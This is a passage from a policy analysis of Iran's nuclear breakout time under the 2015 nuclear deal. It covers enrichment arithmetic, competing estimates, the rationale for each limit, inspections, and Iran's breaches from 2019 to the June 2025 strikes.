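5,060 × 0.9 = 4,554 SWU a year

Iran would need 839 kg of 3.67 percent uranium to make 27.8 kg at 90 percent. It could hold only 202.8 kg, so it would have to make the other 636 kg from natural uranium, which takes 2,961 SWU at 4.66 SWU per kilogram. Enriching the full 839 kg to 90 percent takes another 1,458 SWU, for a total of 4,419 SWU.

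4,419 ÷ 4,554 = 0.97 years, or 11.6 months

This is very close to the year of warning that American negotiators wanted. Without any enriched uranium to start from, the same machines would need 14.1 months, so the stock that the deal let Iran keep shortened the breakout time by about two and a half months.

Suppose the deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and limited the machines, but not Iran's stockpile of 3.67 percent uranium. Once the stockpile reached 839 kg, only 1,458 SWU would remain, which the machines could do in 3.8 months. Iran would have cut the warning time by two-thirds without enriching above the cap.

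The percentage cap would have achieved even less if the deal had not limited centrifuges either. Before the deal, Iran had installed nearly 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and held about 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center. None of its uranium in gas form was above 3.67 percent, so Iran was in effect already meeting the future cap while holding enough material for about six bombs. By the simple formula, that many centrifuges would need only about a month to make the uranium for one bomb. The guide's estimate of breakout time at that point was two to three months.

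Small changes to the cap would have made little difference to breakout time. With plenty of 5 percent uranium, the 5,060 machines would need 3.2 months, compared with 3.8 months with plenty of 3.67 percent uranium. A cap of 20 percent would have let the same machines finish in 23 days. The cap matters mainly because it prevents a country from doing much more of the enrichment in advance.

A limit on the stock would not have worked by itself either. Iran could have stayed within the limit of 202.8 kg of uranium and enriched all of it to 20 percent. That is more than the 147 kg needed for a bomb, and the breakout time would again have been 23 days.

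Breakout time depends on all the limits together, so negotiators can loosen one if they tighten another. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) compares this to adjusting a set of sliders. For example, if the deal had allowed Iran twice as much 3.67 percent uranium, it would have had to cut the number of centrifuges from 5,060 to about 3,980 to keep the breakout time at 11.6 months.

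Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary who negotiated the technical terms, complained that Iranian officials liked to mention their 5,000 centrifuges but not the limits on enrichment and the uranium stockpile. "It's those numbers together that say we have a one-year breakout time," he said in an interview transcribed on The Iran Primer, a United States Institute of Peace website.

### How much the assumptions matter

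An answer of 11.6 months looks more precise than it is. The table shows how the breakout time changes when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change to the calculation | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months |
| Waste from natural uranium at 0.2 percent instead of 0.3 | 13.6 months |
| Waste from natural uranium at 0.5 percent | 9.5 months |
| Each machine does 0.75 SWU a year instead of 0.9 | 14.0 months |
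| Each machine does 1 SWU a year | 10.5 months |
| The goal is 25 kg of 90 percent uranium instead of 27.8 kg | 10.2 months |
| Preparing the plant takes two weeks | 12.1 months |
| Iran reinstalls two cascades of stored IR-1s every month | About 9 months |
| Iran brings 1,000 stored IR-2m machines into use after three months | 7.8 months |

**Waste.** Operators choose the waste level, and a higher level saves time but uses more natural uranium. Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, compares this to squeezing oranges: someone with plenty of them can get the same amount of juice with less effort by squeezing each one lightly. In Bernstein's example, which aims at 95 percent enrichment, doubling the waste level from 0.25 to 0.5 percent cuts the work for each kilogram of uranium-235 from 232 to 172 SWU but more than doubles the natural uranium required. In the JCPOA case, going from 0.3 to 0.5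 percent saves two months but increases the natural uranium required from about 4.4 to 8.7 tonnes.

Leaving more uranium-235 in the waste also saves time with enriched feed, but only if a country has a lot of that feed. With an unlimited stock of 3.67 percent uranium, Iran could let the waste rise from the natural level to 2 percent. This would cut the breakout time from 3.8 to 2.6 months but use 1,465 kg of the stock instead of 839 kg. The stock limit of 202.8 kg rules out this saving, because Iran would have to make the extra feed itself. Waste at 1 percent would then lengthen the breakout by almost three weeks unless the operators recycled it, and even perfect recycling would save no time.

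**Output per machine.** There is much more public information about the IR-1 than about Iran's newer models. The Arms Control Association cites more than a decade of IAEA reports, and a *New York Times* story that the United States had its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions. The IR-1 performed several times below its theoretical capacity, according to *Uranium*, so an estimate based on past output assumes that Iran would not find a way to run the machines much better.

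**Machines in storage.** The deal required Iran to uninstall its surplus centrifuges but let it store them in a monitored hall at Natanz, its main enrichment site. These included about 1,000 IR-2ms, a more advanced model. Albright and Burkhard estimate that each IR-2m provides about 3.6 SWU a year, so together they could do nearly as much enrichment as the 5,060 IR-1s still operating. Whether Iran could reinstall the stored machines during a breakout, and how fast, matters more than any other assumption in the table.

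The effect is larger with modern machines. *Coming Up Short*, a Strategic Simplicity newsletter post, uses a deliberately crude model to apply the JCPOA's limits to the Iran of the mid-2020s. It assumes that Iran could install six cascades a month, as it did in 2025, and that each new centrifuge does about 6 SWU a year. The breakout time then drops to four or five months. Even if Iran started with no enriched uranium and no installed centrifuges, it would need only six or seven months. These figures depend on Iran having enough machines ready to install, which, according to the post, nobody outside Iran can confirm. But they show a weakness in any cap on installed machines, since a country can add better ones after it decides to break out.

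**Start-up time.** Operators need some time to switch a plant from reactor fuel to weapon-grade uranium. Albright and Burkhard allow two weeks in several of their estimates and about three in another. This adds little when the enrichment takes a year, but it would be most of the breakout time for a country with a stock of 60 percent uranium, which the 5,060 IR-1s could enrich to weapon grade in five days. The SWU formula does not include this preparation time.

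Inspectors can weigh a uranium stock precisely, but their published reports may give its enrichment only as a range. In March 2020, after Iran had exceeded the deal's limits, the IAEA reported part of its stock as enriched to "up to" 4.5 percent. Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 3.1 months if the main part of the stock was at 4.5 percent, and 4.6 months if it averaged 3.5 percent and Iran needed about three weeks to get started. At the lower enrichment, the stock was slightly too small for a bomb, so Iran would also have had to enrich some natural uranium. Having just enough enriched uranium to avoid that step would have saved about two weeks.

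Several small differences in assumptions can together more than double the estimated breakout time. If Iran's centrifuges each did 1 SWU a year, its operators accepted waste at 0.5 percent and the goal was 25 kg, the breakout time would be about 7.5 months. With 0.75 SWU, waste at 0.2 percent and a goal of 27.8 kg, it would be more than 16 months. The number of centrifuges is the same in both cases, and analysts have used or could defend all of these values.

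### Comparison with published estimates

The official American estimate of Iran's breakout time under the deal was at least one year. Moniz gave it to the Senate in 2015, along with an estimate of two to three months before the deal. Most independent estimates for the deal's first ten years are similar to the one-year figure, though their methods differ.

Albright and Burkhard, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, calculated a breakout time of 12.4 months. Unlike the simple calculation above, their model assumes that Iran reinstalls its stored IR-1s and aims for 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Those two changes would lower the simple formula's result to about eight months. But Albright and Burkhard also correct for the inefficiency of Iran's cascades, using computer simulations made with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. They warn that the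 ideal formula gives times that are much too short for a program like Iran's, and their corrections presumably account for most of the difference.

The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons programs, also estimated a breakout time of a year for 5,060 machines. It assumed a lower output of 0.79 SWU per machine and ignored the permitted stock, both of which lengthen the estimate. But it assumed a bomb would need less uranium, about 20 kg of weapon-grade material before processing losses, which shortens the estimate. With an ample supply of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, its estimate for the same machines was 2.9 months.

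Strategic Simplicity calculates that enrichment would take nine months under the original deal if Iran reinstalled two cascades of old machines a month. The simple formula also gives about nine months at that rate. Strategic Simplicity then adds time to rearrange the plant, which brings its estimate closer to a year.

The agreement on twelve months is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The simple calculation leaves out reinstalled machines, which would shorten the time, and the inefficiency of real cascades, which would lengthen it, and these two omissions happen to roughly cancel out. *Uranium* reports that some experts outside government thought the true figure was lower by a few months or more. They expected Iran to improve the IR-1, rearrange its cascades, build up more than 300 kg of uranium or bring machines out of storage. Albright and Burkhard's own estimate falls to seven or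 eight months if Iran also reinstalls the IR-2ms. They report that officials at the US Department of Energy had assumed it would not, but they thought it likely that Iran would, because these were among its best machines and it had many of them.

Shortly before the deal, Heinonen also estimated a breakout time of less than a year. He calculated that with 6,500 IR-1s, Iran would need about nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight months if it kept 500 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride. The final deal allowed fewer machines and less material, which accounts for much of the difference.

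The widest disagreement was over Iran's position before the deal. A study on a website close to the Iranian government put the breakout time at 18 months or more, while American officials put it at about two. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, traced the gap to a handful of assumptions:

- The Iranian study took 6,000 SWU as the work for one bomb and then raised it to 10,000 to allow for losses, although its figures for machine output already reflected them. Without this double counting, its range of 12 to 18 months falls to between 6.7 and 10.5.
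- It started from natural uranium and ignored the tonnes of 3.5 percent uranium that Iran already had. Using that stock brings the time down to between 2.2 and 3.5 months.
- It counted only the 9,000 or so IR-1s that were enriching uranium, when about as many again stood installed but idle. Using them all halves the time, to between 1.1 and 1.8 months.
- It allowed six months to rearrange the cascades. Albright and Stricker thought this would take a matter of weeks, which makes the total two to three months.

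Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, also objected to the allowance for losses in The Iran Primer's *Analysis of Iranian Breakout Calculations* because the significant quantity already allows for them.

The corrections are persuasive because they keep the Iranian study's own range for machine output and its figure of 6,000 SWU. The largest correction is for the stock of enriched uranium, which Iran's inspectors and its critics agreed existed. Leaving it out made the breakout time look about three times as long.

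## How the 2015 Iran deal turned one year into limits

The American negotiators started with the warning time they wanted, one year, and worked backwards to find combinations of centrifuge numbers, stockpile size and enrichment level that would give it. Many combinations would work. If each IR-1 centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year, for example, the simple formula allows about 5,960 centrifuges for a country with no enriched uranium, 4,910 for one with 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, and 4,210 for one with 500 kg. The final deal allowed 300 kg and 5,060 centrifuges.

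In a March 2015 briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015), a senior American official told reporters that government analysts calculated the breakout time for each plausible combination of terms the talks produced. Seven national laboratories and two plants in the nuclear weapons complex took part. Each of the six powers kept its own model private, but the official said their results were "remarkably similar". Those results were estimates of how long Iran would need under a given set of limits, and their similarity had no bearing on whether a year was the right amount of time to ask for.

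### Why one year

In April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that Iran's breakout time was about two months (Iran Watch, *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, 2014). He said six to twelve months would be "significantly more", but did not promise to settle for that. Robert Menendez, the committee's chairman, objected that every round of sanctions had taken at least six months to become enforceable, so a window of six to twelve months would leave a president to choose between a nuclear-armed Iran and military action. Kerry answered that sanctions would not make the difference if Iran openly raced for a bomb, and that the United States would probably respond at once.

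Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, until recently the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said that a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October 2014 Kerry was calling a minimum of one year the standard for the talks, and early in 2015 the British foreign secretary called it the six powers' "key red line". According to Chin and Lincy, the assumption was that a year would be long enough to detect a violation, try new sanctions and, if those failed, use force.

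At a briefing in March 2015, a reporter asked why the Americans had picked one year instead of nine months or fifteen. According to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a column hostile to the talks, the official who answered first said it had been so long that he or she would have to go back and check, then cited complicated classified calculations. Such calculations can show that certain limits give a year's warning, but whether a year is enough depends on how fast governments act. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014), which opposed the target from the other side, called breakout "arbitrary and highly political".

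In a fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Olli Heinonen estimated how much of the year it would take to detect a violation and respond. If Iran did not hide the violation, the IAEA would detect it within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did hide it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and a second set to confirm them at least one more. That would leave at most nine months, and Heinonen warned that delays and disputes could easily use up several of those. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, made a similar argument with Heinonen and another co-author in an article reprinted in Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*. They thought American intelligence agencies might need months to become confident enough to bring a case to the president.

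Chin and Lincy doubted that a year was long enough for new sanctions to work. They cited the physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it "illusory" that sanctions would change the mind of a government that had already decided to break an agreement in full view of inspectors. But according to Iran International, Robert Einhorn, a former State Department arms control official, said in 2022 that even six months would be enough to respond to an open breakout, militarily if necessary. Both views can be right, because a year is ample time to bomb an enrichment plant and probably too little for economic pressure to work. The one-year target therefore made most sense for governments that were prepared to use force.

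The negotiators also had to decide how long the one-year margin should last. Their guidance was to hold it for a decade or more, according to Defense One. In February 2015 an official promised only "a double-digit number of years" and conceded to reporters that this meant at least ten (*Background Briefing*, 2015).

### What each limit was for

The limits are in *Annex I*, the technical part of the deal, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). They run from Implementation Day, January 16, 2016, unless the annex specifies otherwise.

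| Limit | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to at most 3.67 percent | 15 years | Keeps Iran from doing more of the separative work in advance |
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years | Leaves too little enriched material for one bomb |
| At most 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium | 10 years | Sets the speed of a breakout |
| Only small-scale testing of advanced centrifuges | 10 years, looser from year 8½ | Keeps faster machines out of production |
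| No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | Leaves one enrichment site to watch |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | Makes a secret plant harder to equip |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Makes a secret plant harder to supply |

The annex gives no reason for the odd figure of 3.67 percent. It is within the usual range for power-reactor fuel, and it is also the maximum enrichment of the fuel for Iran's research reactor at Arak, which the parties agreed to redesign to produce much less plutonium. The text does not settle whether the cap came from the reactor design or the other way round. The exact number mattered little for breakout time, since a 5 percent cap would have given nearly as much.

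The stock limit required a much larger change. Moniz testified that Iran held the equivalent of almost 12,000 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, so it had to give up nearly 98 percent of it, according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal*. Iran could dilute the excess to the natural level, or sell it abroad and take natural uranium in return. Either way, Iran would still have uranium but lose the separative work used to enrich the excess.

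Shortly before the final deal, Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, estimated in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that simple dilution would deal with about 70 percent of the stock. Much of the rest was oxide or had become stuck halfway through a poorly working conversion plant, and Iran would have to turn it back into gas before diluting it. Shipping everything out would avoid that extra step. Iran had ruled this out, but Nephew noted that it had ruled things out before. The final text allowed both methods, and by Implementation Day the IAEA had certified that 98 percent of the stockpile was gone, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

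The deal set stricter terms for uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Iran had to make it into fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, send it abroad or dilute it to 3.67 percent or less. If Iran could not buy new fuel for that reactor, the other parties would supply 19.75 percent oxide in lots of about 5 kg. They would send each new lot only after inspectors verified that Iran had made the last one into fuel or targets for making isotopes. Iran would need about 147 kg of 20 percent uranium for a bomb, so a single lot would not help it much.

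Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed but could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Those 5,060 were at Natanz, in up to 30 cascades "in their current configurations", and the other 1,044 stayed at Fordow. The negotiators presumably counted machines that were already at Natanz, which would explain why the limit of 5,060 is not a round number.

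Iran had to store its surplus machines and much of the pipework and electrical equipment that connected them. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* that Iran would obviously use about 14,000 stored machines in a breakout, and that the deal should require their destruction. Nephew agreed that Iran would use them but replied that installing them takes time. Iran had added just over 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the following year.

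That record supports Nephew's case less than he suggests, because it comes to about 450 machines a month, faster than the two cascades a month that bring the simple estimate down to nine months. He argues more convincingly that inspectors would notice the work quickly, so other governments could start responding while most of the machines were still in storage. He also had a good reason for not destroying them. Without spares, Iran would have demanded a factory to replace the IR-1s that broke, and a legal factory would have made an illegal one harder to spot. Under the annex, Iran could use stored IR-1s only to replace failed ones, and could make more only if its stock of spares fell to 500.

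Heinonen cited estimates that advanced centrifuges would be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1. If so, about 500 or fewer could do the work of all 5,060 IR-1s. The annex therefore set detailed limits on research. For most of the first decade, Iran could test one IR-5 and a cascade of up to ten IR-4s, and it could move from testing single IR-6s and IR-8s to testing them in small and intermediate cascades. Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams from the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades through welded pipes, so that the tests would produce data but no enriched uranium. It could study entirely new models only in computer simulations unless the Joint Commission, which included all the parties to the deal, approved a prototype.

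Fordow is underground, so it would be hard to attack in a military response to a breakout. Iran agreed to turn it into a research centre with no nuclear material. Two of its six remaining cascades would make stable isotopes, for uses such as medicine, in a joint project with Russia, and the other four would stand idle. Natanz would be Iran's only permitted enrichment site for 15 years, so enrichment anywhere else in the country would be a violation, whatever its level or purpose.

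### Checking the numbers

The IAEA could visit Natanz and Fordow every day. Iran agreed to let the agency install instruments that continuously measure enrichment on the production line, and electronic seals that transmit their status to inspectors. Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, with long-term visas and working space at the sites. The limits do not specify a procedure for measuring the performance of three centrifuge models, and the parties had to agree on one.

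All this applies to sites that inspectors know about. American officials considered a secret plant the most likely route to a bomb, and in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations* they explained why monitoring had to cover the whole supply chain. A secret plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so if inspectors track uranium from the mines onward and count centrifuge rotor tubes, a diversion should show up as a gap in their records.

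The annex set a timetable for access to suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to state its concerns and hear Iran's explanation. Once it formally requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree, the Joint Commission then had up to seven days to advise, and Iran had three more to comply. Critics attacked this 24-day process as too slow. The commission needed only five of its eight votes, so the United States, the European Union and the three European states could outvote Iran, Russia and China. But the initial exchange between the IAEA and Iran had no deadline, so Iran could delay a visit for longer than 24 days.

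Moniz replied that inspectors can find microscopic traces of nuclear material even after a cleanup. In 2003 Iran delayed access to a suspicious site in Tehran for six months and tried hard to clean it up, but the IAEA's samples still revealed nuclear activity. This is strong evidence that inspectors could detect enrichment after a 24-day delay, which is a small part of a one-year margin. It is less reassuring about weapons research that involves no nuclear material and leaves no such traces.

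### What counted towards the 300 kg

It was hard to decide which uranium to count toward the stock limit, which otherwise looks like the easiest limit to check. Kuperman feared that it would cover only gas, and that Iran could keep large amounts of uranium in solid form and convert it back within weeks. Nephew thought this misread the framework the parties announced in April 2015. An American fact sheet said that Iran would reduce its stock from about 10,000 kg, but Iran had never had that much low-enriched uranium gas, so the figure had to include oxide. Nephew conceded that an earlier American fact sheet, finished at two in the morning, had used the term loosely.

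The final text settled the point by limiting the stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". But reactor fuel is also enriched uranium, and a power reactor holds tonnes of it, so the annex exempted Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors and other foreign-made fuel that met international standards. Fuel made in Iran counted toward the limit unless a technical working group decided that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. The group had a year to develop objective criteria, which might include impurities in the fuel or a chemical form that would have to be dissolved and purified first.

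Whether a kilogram of enriched uranium counted toward the limit therefore depended on how quickly Iran could use it in a breakout. That test suits the limit's purpose, but weighing the uranium cannot settle it, so a committee had to interpret even this concrete number.

### Limits that expire

President Obama told the negotiators not to think of the agreement as lasting a set number of years. Some provisions would last 10, 15, 20 or 25 years, and others would have no end date, such as a ban on several kinds of work that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive. The one-year breakout time would last only for the shortest of these periods. After about a decade, it "tails down slowly", as Kerry put it in July 2015.

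Critics thought this gave away too much. In *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, Rademaker accepted for the sake of argument that the deal would provide a one-year breakout time, but asked why that should stop mattering after 10 to 15 years if it mattered so much in 2015. Ed Royce, Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Iran would get permanent sanctions relief in return for temporary restrictions. Bob Corker, Menendez's successor as chairman in the Senate, said Iran could get a weapon just by abiding by the agreement.

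The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, with its stock still at 300 kg, Iran would need the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges to cut the breakout time to four weeks. Iran could reach that capacity with 6,500 machines that each had ten times the output of an IR-1. From the end of year 8, it could begin making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at first without rotors. At that rate, making 6,500 machines would take about 16 years. The larger danger came after year 15, when the limits on stock and enrichment level would also end.

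Kerry mainly replied that if Congress rejected the deal, the situation critics feared in year 15 would begin the next day, without the inspections. This is a good argument if the alternative was no deal, but it does not answer Rademaker's question. Elsewhere, the administration answered that Iran would have time to earn trust, and that the aim was eventually to treat it like any other Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons. Royce fairly described that as a bet on a changed Iran.

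The deal let Iran continue some centrifuge research, which made the bet riskier. Menendez had warned in 2014 that better centrifuges would keep shrinking the warning time, and Heinonen named advanced models as perhaps the most important threat to the one-year margin. The issue was so difficult that negotiators settled it only at six in the morning on the day they announced the framework. Moniz argued that the deal would slow the research substantially and confine it to Natanz, while Kerry pointed out that without a deal Iran could install better machines whenever it liked. The restrictions could delay what Iran learned about centrifuges, but Iran could not later hand over that knowledge the way it could hand over surplus uranium.

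### No enrichment, or a right to enrich

Many critics wanted no Iranian enrichment at all. In 2014 Menendez cited a letter in which 83 senators called for dismantling Iran's nuclear weapons programme and said Iran did not need a plant like Fordow. Chin and Lincy added that an agreement permitting enrichment would reward a country that had repeatedly violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ignored Security Council resolutions telling it to stop enriching. American allies might then ask for their own enrichment plants, on the same condition that they stay a year from a bomb.

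In The Iran Primer's *Nuke Talks*, Kerry answered that the United States had once refused to talk to Iran and insisted that it have no nuclear programme at all. The number of centrifuges then "skyrocketed", by his count from 163 in 2003 to 19,000. He told Congress that Iran had already mastered enrichment, so expecting it to capitulate completely was a fantasy. The record does show that demanding no programme while refusing to negotiate had failed. It is weaker evidence about what negotiators could have obtained in 2015, when Iran was under much heavier sanctions. Royce thought the Americans had not made full use of a strong bargaining position.

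Iran claimed a right to enrich uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment, and the 2013 interim agreement used this gap. According to the text in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, Iran would "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", and a separate sentence provided for a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". Iran could therefore present the programme as recognition of its right to enrich, while the United States could reply that it had accepted a programme without recognising such a right.

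Iran also had an economic argument for enrichment. A few countries control the supply of enriched uranium, and Iran wanted at least to make its own fuel (Jahanpour, 2015). Jahanpour reports that the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, spoke of at least 190,000 centrifuges, roughly enough for one large power reactor if they were IR-1s. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) rejected a halfway compromise of 100,000 and suggested starting at about 10,000 SWU a year, with the product going to Russia to be made into fuel for Bushehr. The final deal allowed less than half that amount, or about 3 percent of what Bushehr needs. Iran kept enrichment in principle, but for at least ten years it gave up any prospect of fuelling a power reactor by itself.

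The argument was still going on in 2026. According to Roll Call, American officials told reporters that they had offered Iran free nuclear fuel forever, while Iran's proposal would have let it keep enriching uranium. Free fuel would have kept Iran's reactor running but left Iran dependent on foreign suppliers.

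## What happened to Iran's limits from 2016 to 2026

Iran kept to the deal's enrichment limits for more than three years after they took effect in January 2016. It then broke them in steps that inspectors measured and reported publicly, and since June 2025 it has kept inspectors away from its stock of enriched uranium. This record is the main evidence on whether numerical limits hold and whether other governments find out when a country breaks them. An earlier limit, which Israel announced and Iran never accepted, is a useful comparison.

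### Israel's red line of 2012

In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line near the top. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough 20 percent enriched uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment. Netanyahu named no quantity, but analysts put the amount at about 240 to 250 kg of uranium hexafluoride. The simple formula gives a similar figure, since the 147 kg of 20 percent uranium needed for a bomb weighs about 217 kg as hexafluoride, before any losses.

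Iran stayed below the line without halting production by turning much of its gas enriched to 20 percent into oxide, the form it needed to make fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor. By November 2013 Iran had made about 410 kg of the gas but had only 196 kg left. The interim agreement reached that month ended production at 20 percent, and Iran diluted or converted what remained.

The threat of an attack may have encouraged this restraint. But Iran had begun the conversion before Netanyahu's speech, and it needed reactor fuel. The line also had a gap, because Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas. The 2015 deal closed that gap by counting uranium in every chemical form.

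### From 3.67 to 60 percent

The IAEA verified that Iran was carrying out its commitments from January 16, 2016 to May 8, 2019, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran thus kept implementing the deal for a year after President Trump announced the American withdrawal on May 8, 2018. It then dropped its commitments step by step, and stopped implementing them altogether on February 23, 2021.

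Iran's first breaches were tiny. On July 1, 2019, the IAEA reported that Iran had 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, 2.2 kg over the limit (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, 2020). A week later it reported enrichment of up to 4.5 percent. By the simple formula, an extra 2.2 kg of 3.67 percent uranium would have brought a bomb less than a day closer. The breaches mattered more as a signal. Iranian leaders had threatened to reduce compliance after the American withdrawal, and inspectors could weigh the stock so precisely that Iran could exceed the limit by 1 percent and be sure everyone would know.

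The table lists the main steps beside breakout estimates from about the same time. Most of the dates come from *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), and most of the official American estimates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The 2021 estimate is from CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, and *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported the September 2023 estimate.

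| Date | Step or measurement | Breakout estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2019 | Iran implements the deal | At least one year (US government) |
| July 2019 | Stock of 205.0 kg; enrichment up to 4.5 percent | Barely changed, by the simple formula |
| August 2020 | Stock of 2,105 kg, ten times the limit | 3.5 months (Albright and colleagues) |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 percent at Fordow | |
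| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 percent | A couple of months (CSIS) |
| March 2022 | | As little as one week (State Department official) |
| June 2022 | 43.1 kg at 60 percent | "Zero" (Albright and Burkhard) |
| January 2023 | Particles of up to 84 percent at Fordow | 10 to 15 days (General Mark Milley, in March) |
| September 2023 | Iran slows production of HEU and dilutes some | 12 days (Institute for Science and International Security) |
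| May 2025 | 408.6 kg at 60 percent | Probably less than one week (Defense Intelligence Agency) |
| June 13, 2025 | 440.9 kg at 60 percent | |

The breakout estimates fell from a year to about a week in under three years and then hardly moved, although Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew tenfold between June 2022 and June 2025. Once a country has enough of this material for one bomb, more of it does little to speed up the first bomb but increases the number that could follow. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that by May 2025 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in less than two weeks.

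The breakout time of zero uses a different definition of breakout. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that 43.1 kg of 60 percent uranium was slightly more than a significant quantity, so Iran could have made an explosive from it without enriching it further. They thought enriching it to 90 percent would take a few weeks with a few cascades of advanced centrifuges. Their estimate of the time to weapon-grade uranium was longer than the one the State Department had given three months earlier. Milley, then the top American military officer, also gave a longer time than the State Department, in testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2023). Differences of a week or two between such estimates probably reflect different assumptions more than any change in Iran.

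Iran often announced its steps before taking them. In July 2020, for example, it wrote to the IAEA that it would move three cascades of advanced centrifuges into the main halls at Natanz. It sometimes did less than it had announced. In January 2020 it declared that it would no longer observe the limit on centrifuges, but inspectors found in September that it was still running no more than 5,060 IR-1s at the main Natanz plant.

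Inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to 84 percent in samples taken at Fordow on January 22, 2023, and later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium above 60 percent. Environmental sampling can detect a grade of uranium that a plant never collected as product, but inspectors could not tell from the particles alone whether anyone had made them on purpose.

Meanwhile, inspectors were seeing less of the programme. From February 2021 Iran kept them out of the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. Iran let the agency put some cameras back in 2023 but withheld the recordings. The agency could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, so it knew the size of the stockpile and the number of installed centrifuges. It no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had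 built, and it says it will never be able to restore that record.

### Measurement without a response

The one-year margin was suited to countering a sudden dash for a bomb, in which one discovery would set off an international response. Iran instead used up nearly all of the warning time in public, in small steps over almost three years. Each step made the next look modest, and no single report gave an obvious new reason to act.

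The United States had also already used its main penalty by reimposing its own sanctions in 2018, while Iran was still complying. It could add more sanctions, but it could no longer threaten to withdraw sanctions relief. The European parties could restore the UN sanctions, but they waited until 2025 to do so.

The measurements also did not show that Iran was making a weapon. In an assessment published in 2025, American intelligence agencies stated that it was not, and that the Supreme Leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. Governments that accepted every figure in the table could therefore still disagree about whether to act.

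Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, long after Iran had passed the red line of 2012. In May 2025, Iran held 274.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent (about 406 kg as hexafluoride), as well as the much more useful 60 percent material.

The day before, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Enriching to 60 percent did not in itself breach that agreement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no maximum enrichment level. The cap existed only in the 2015 deal, which the United States had left and Iran had stopped implementing.

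### The strikes of June 2025

The United States joined Israel's campaign on June 22, attacking three nuclear facilities, and the campaign ended on June 24. Inspectors had been at Fordow on June 10 and at the pilot plant at Natanz on June 11, so their knowledge of both was almost current when the bombing began. The figure of 440.9 kg is partly an estimate, but the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium in total, nearly 49 times the deal's limit.

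The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. After that, the agency depended on commercial satellite images and open sources, which showed extensive damage at Natanz. Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought it "extremely unlikely" that those at the bombed sites had survived.

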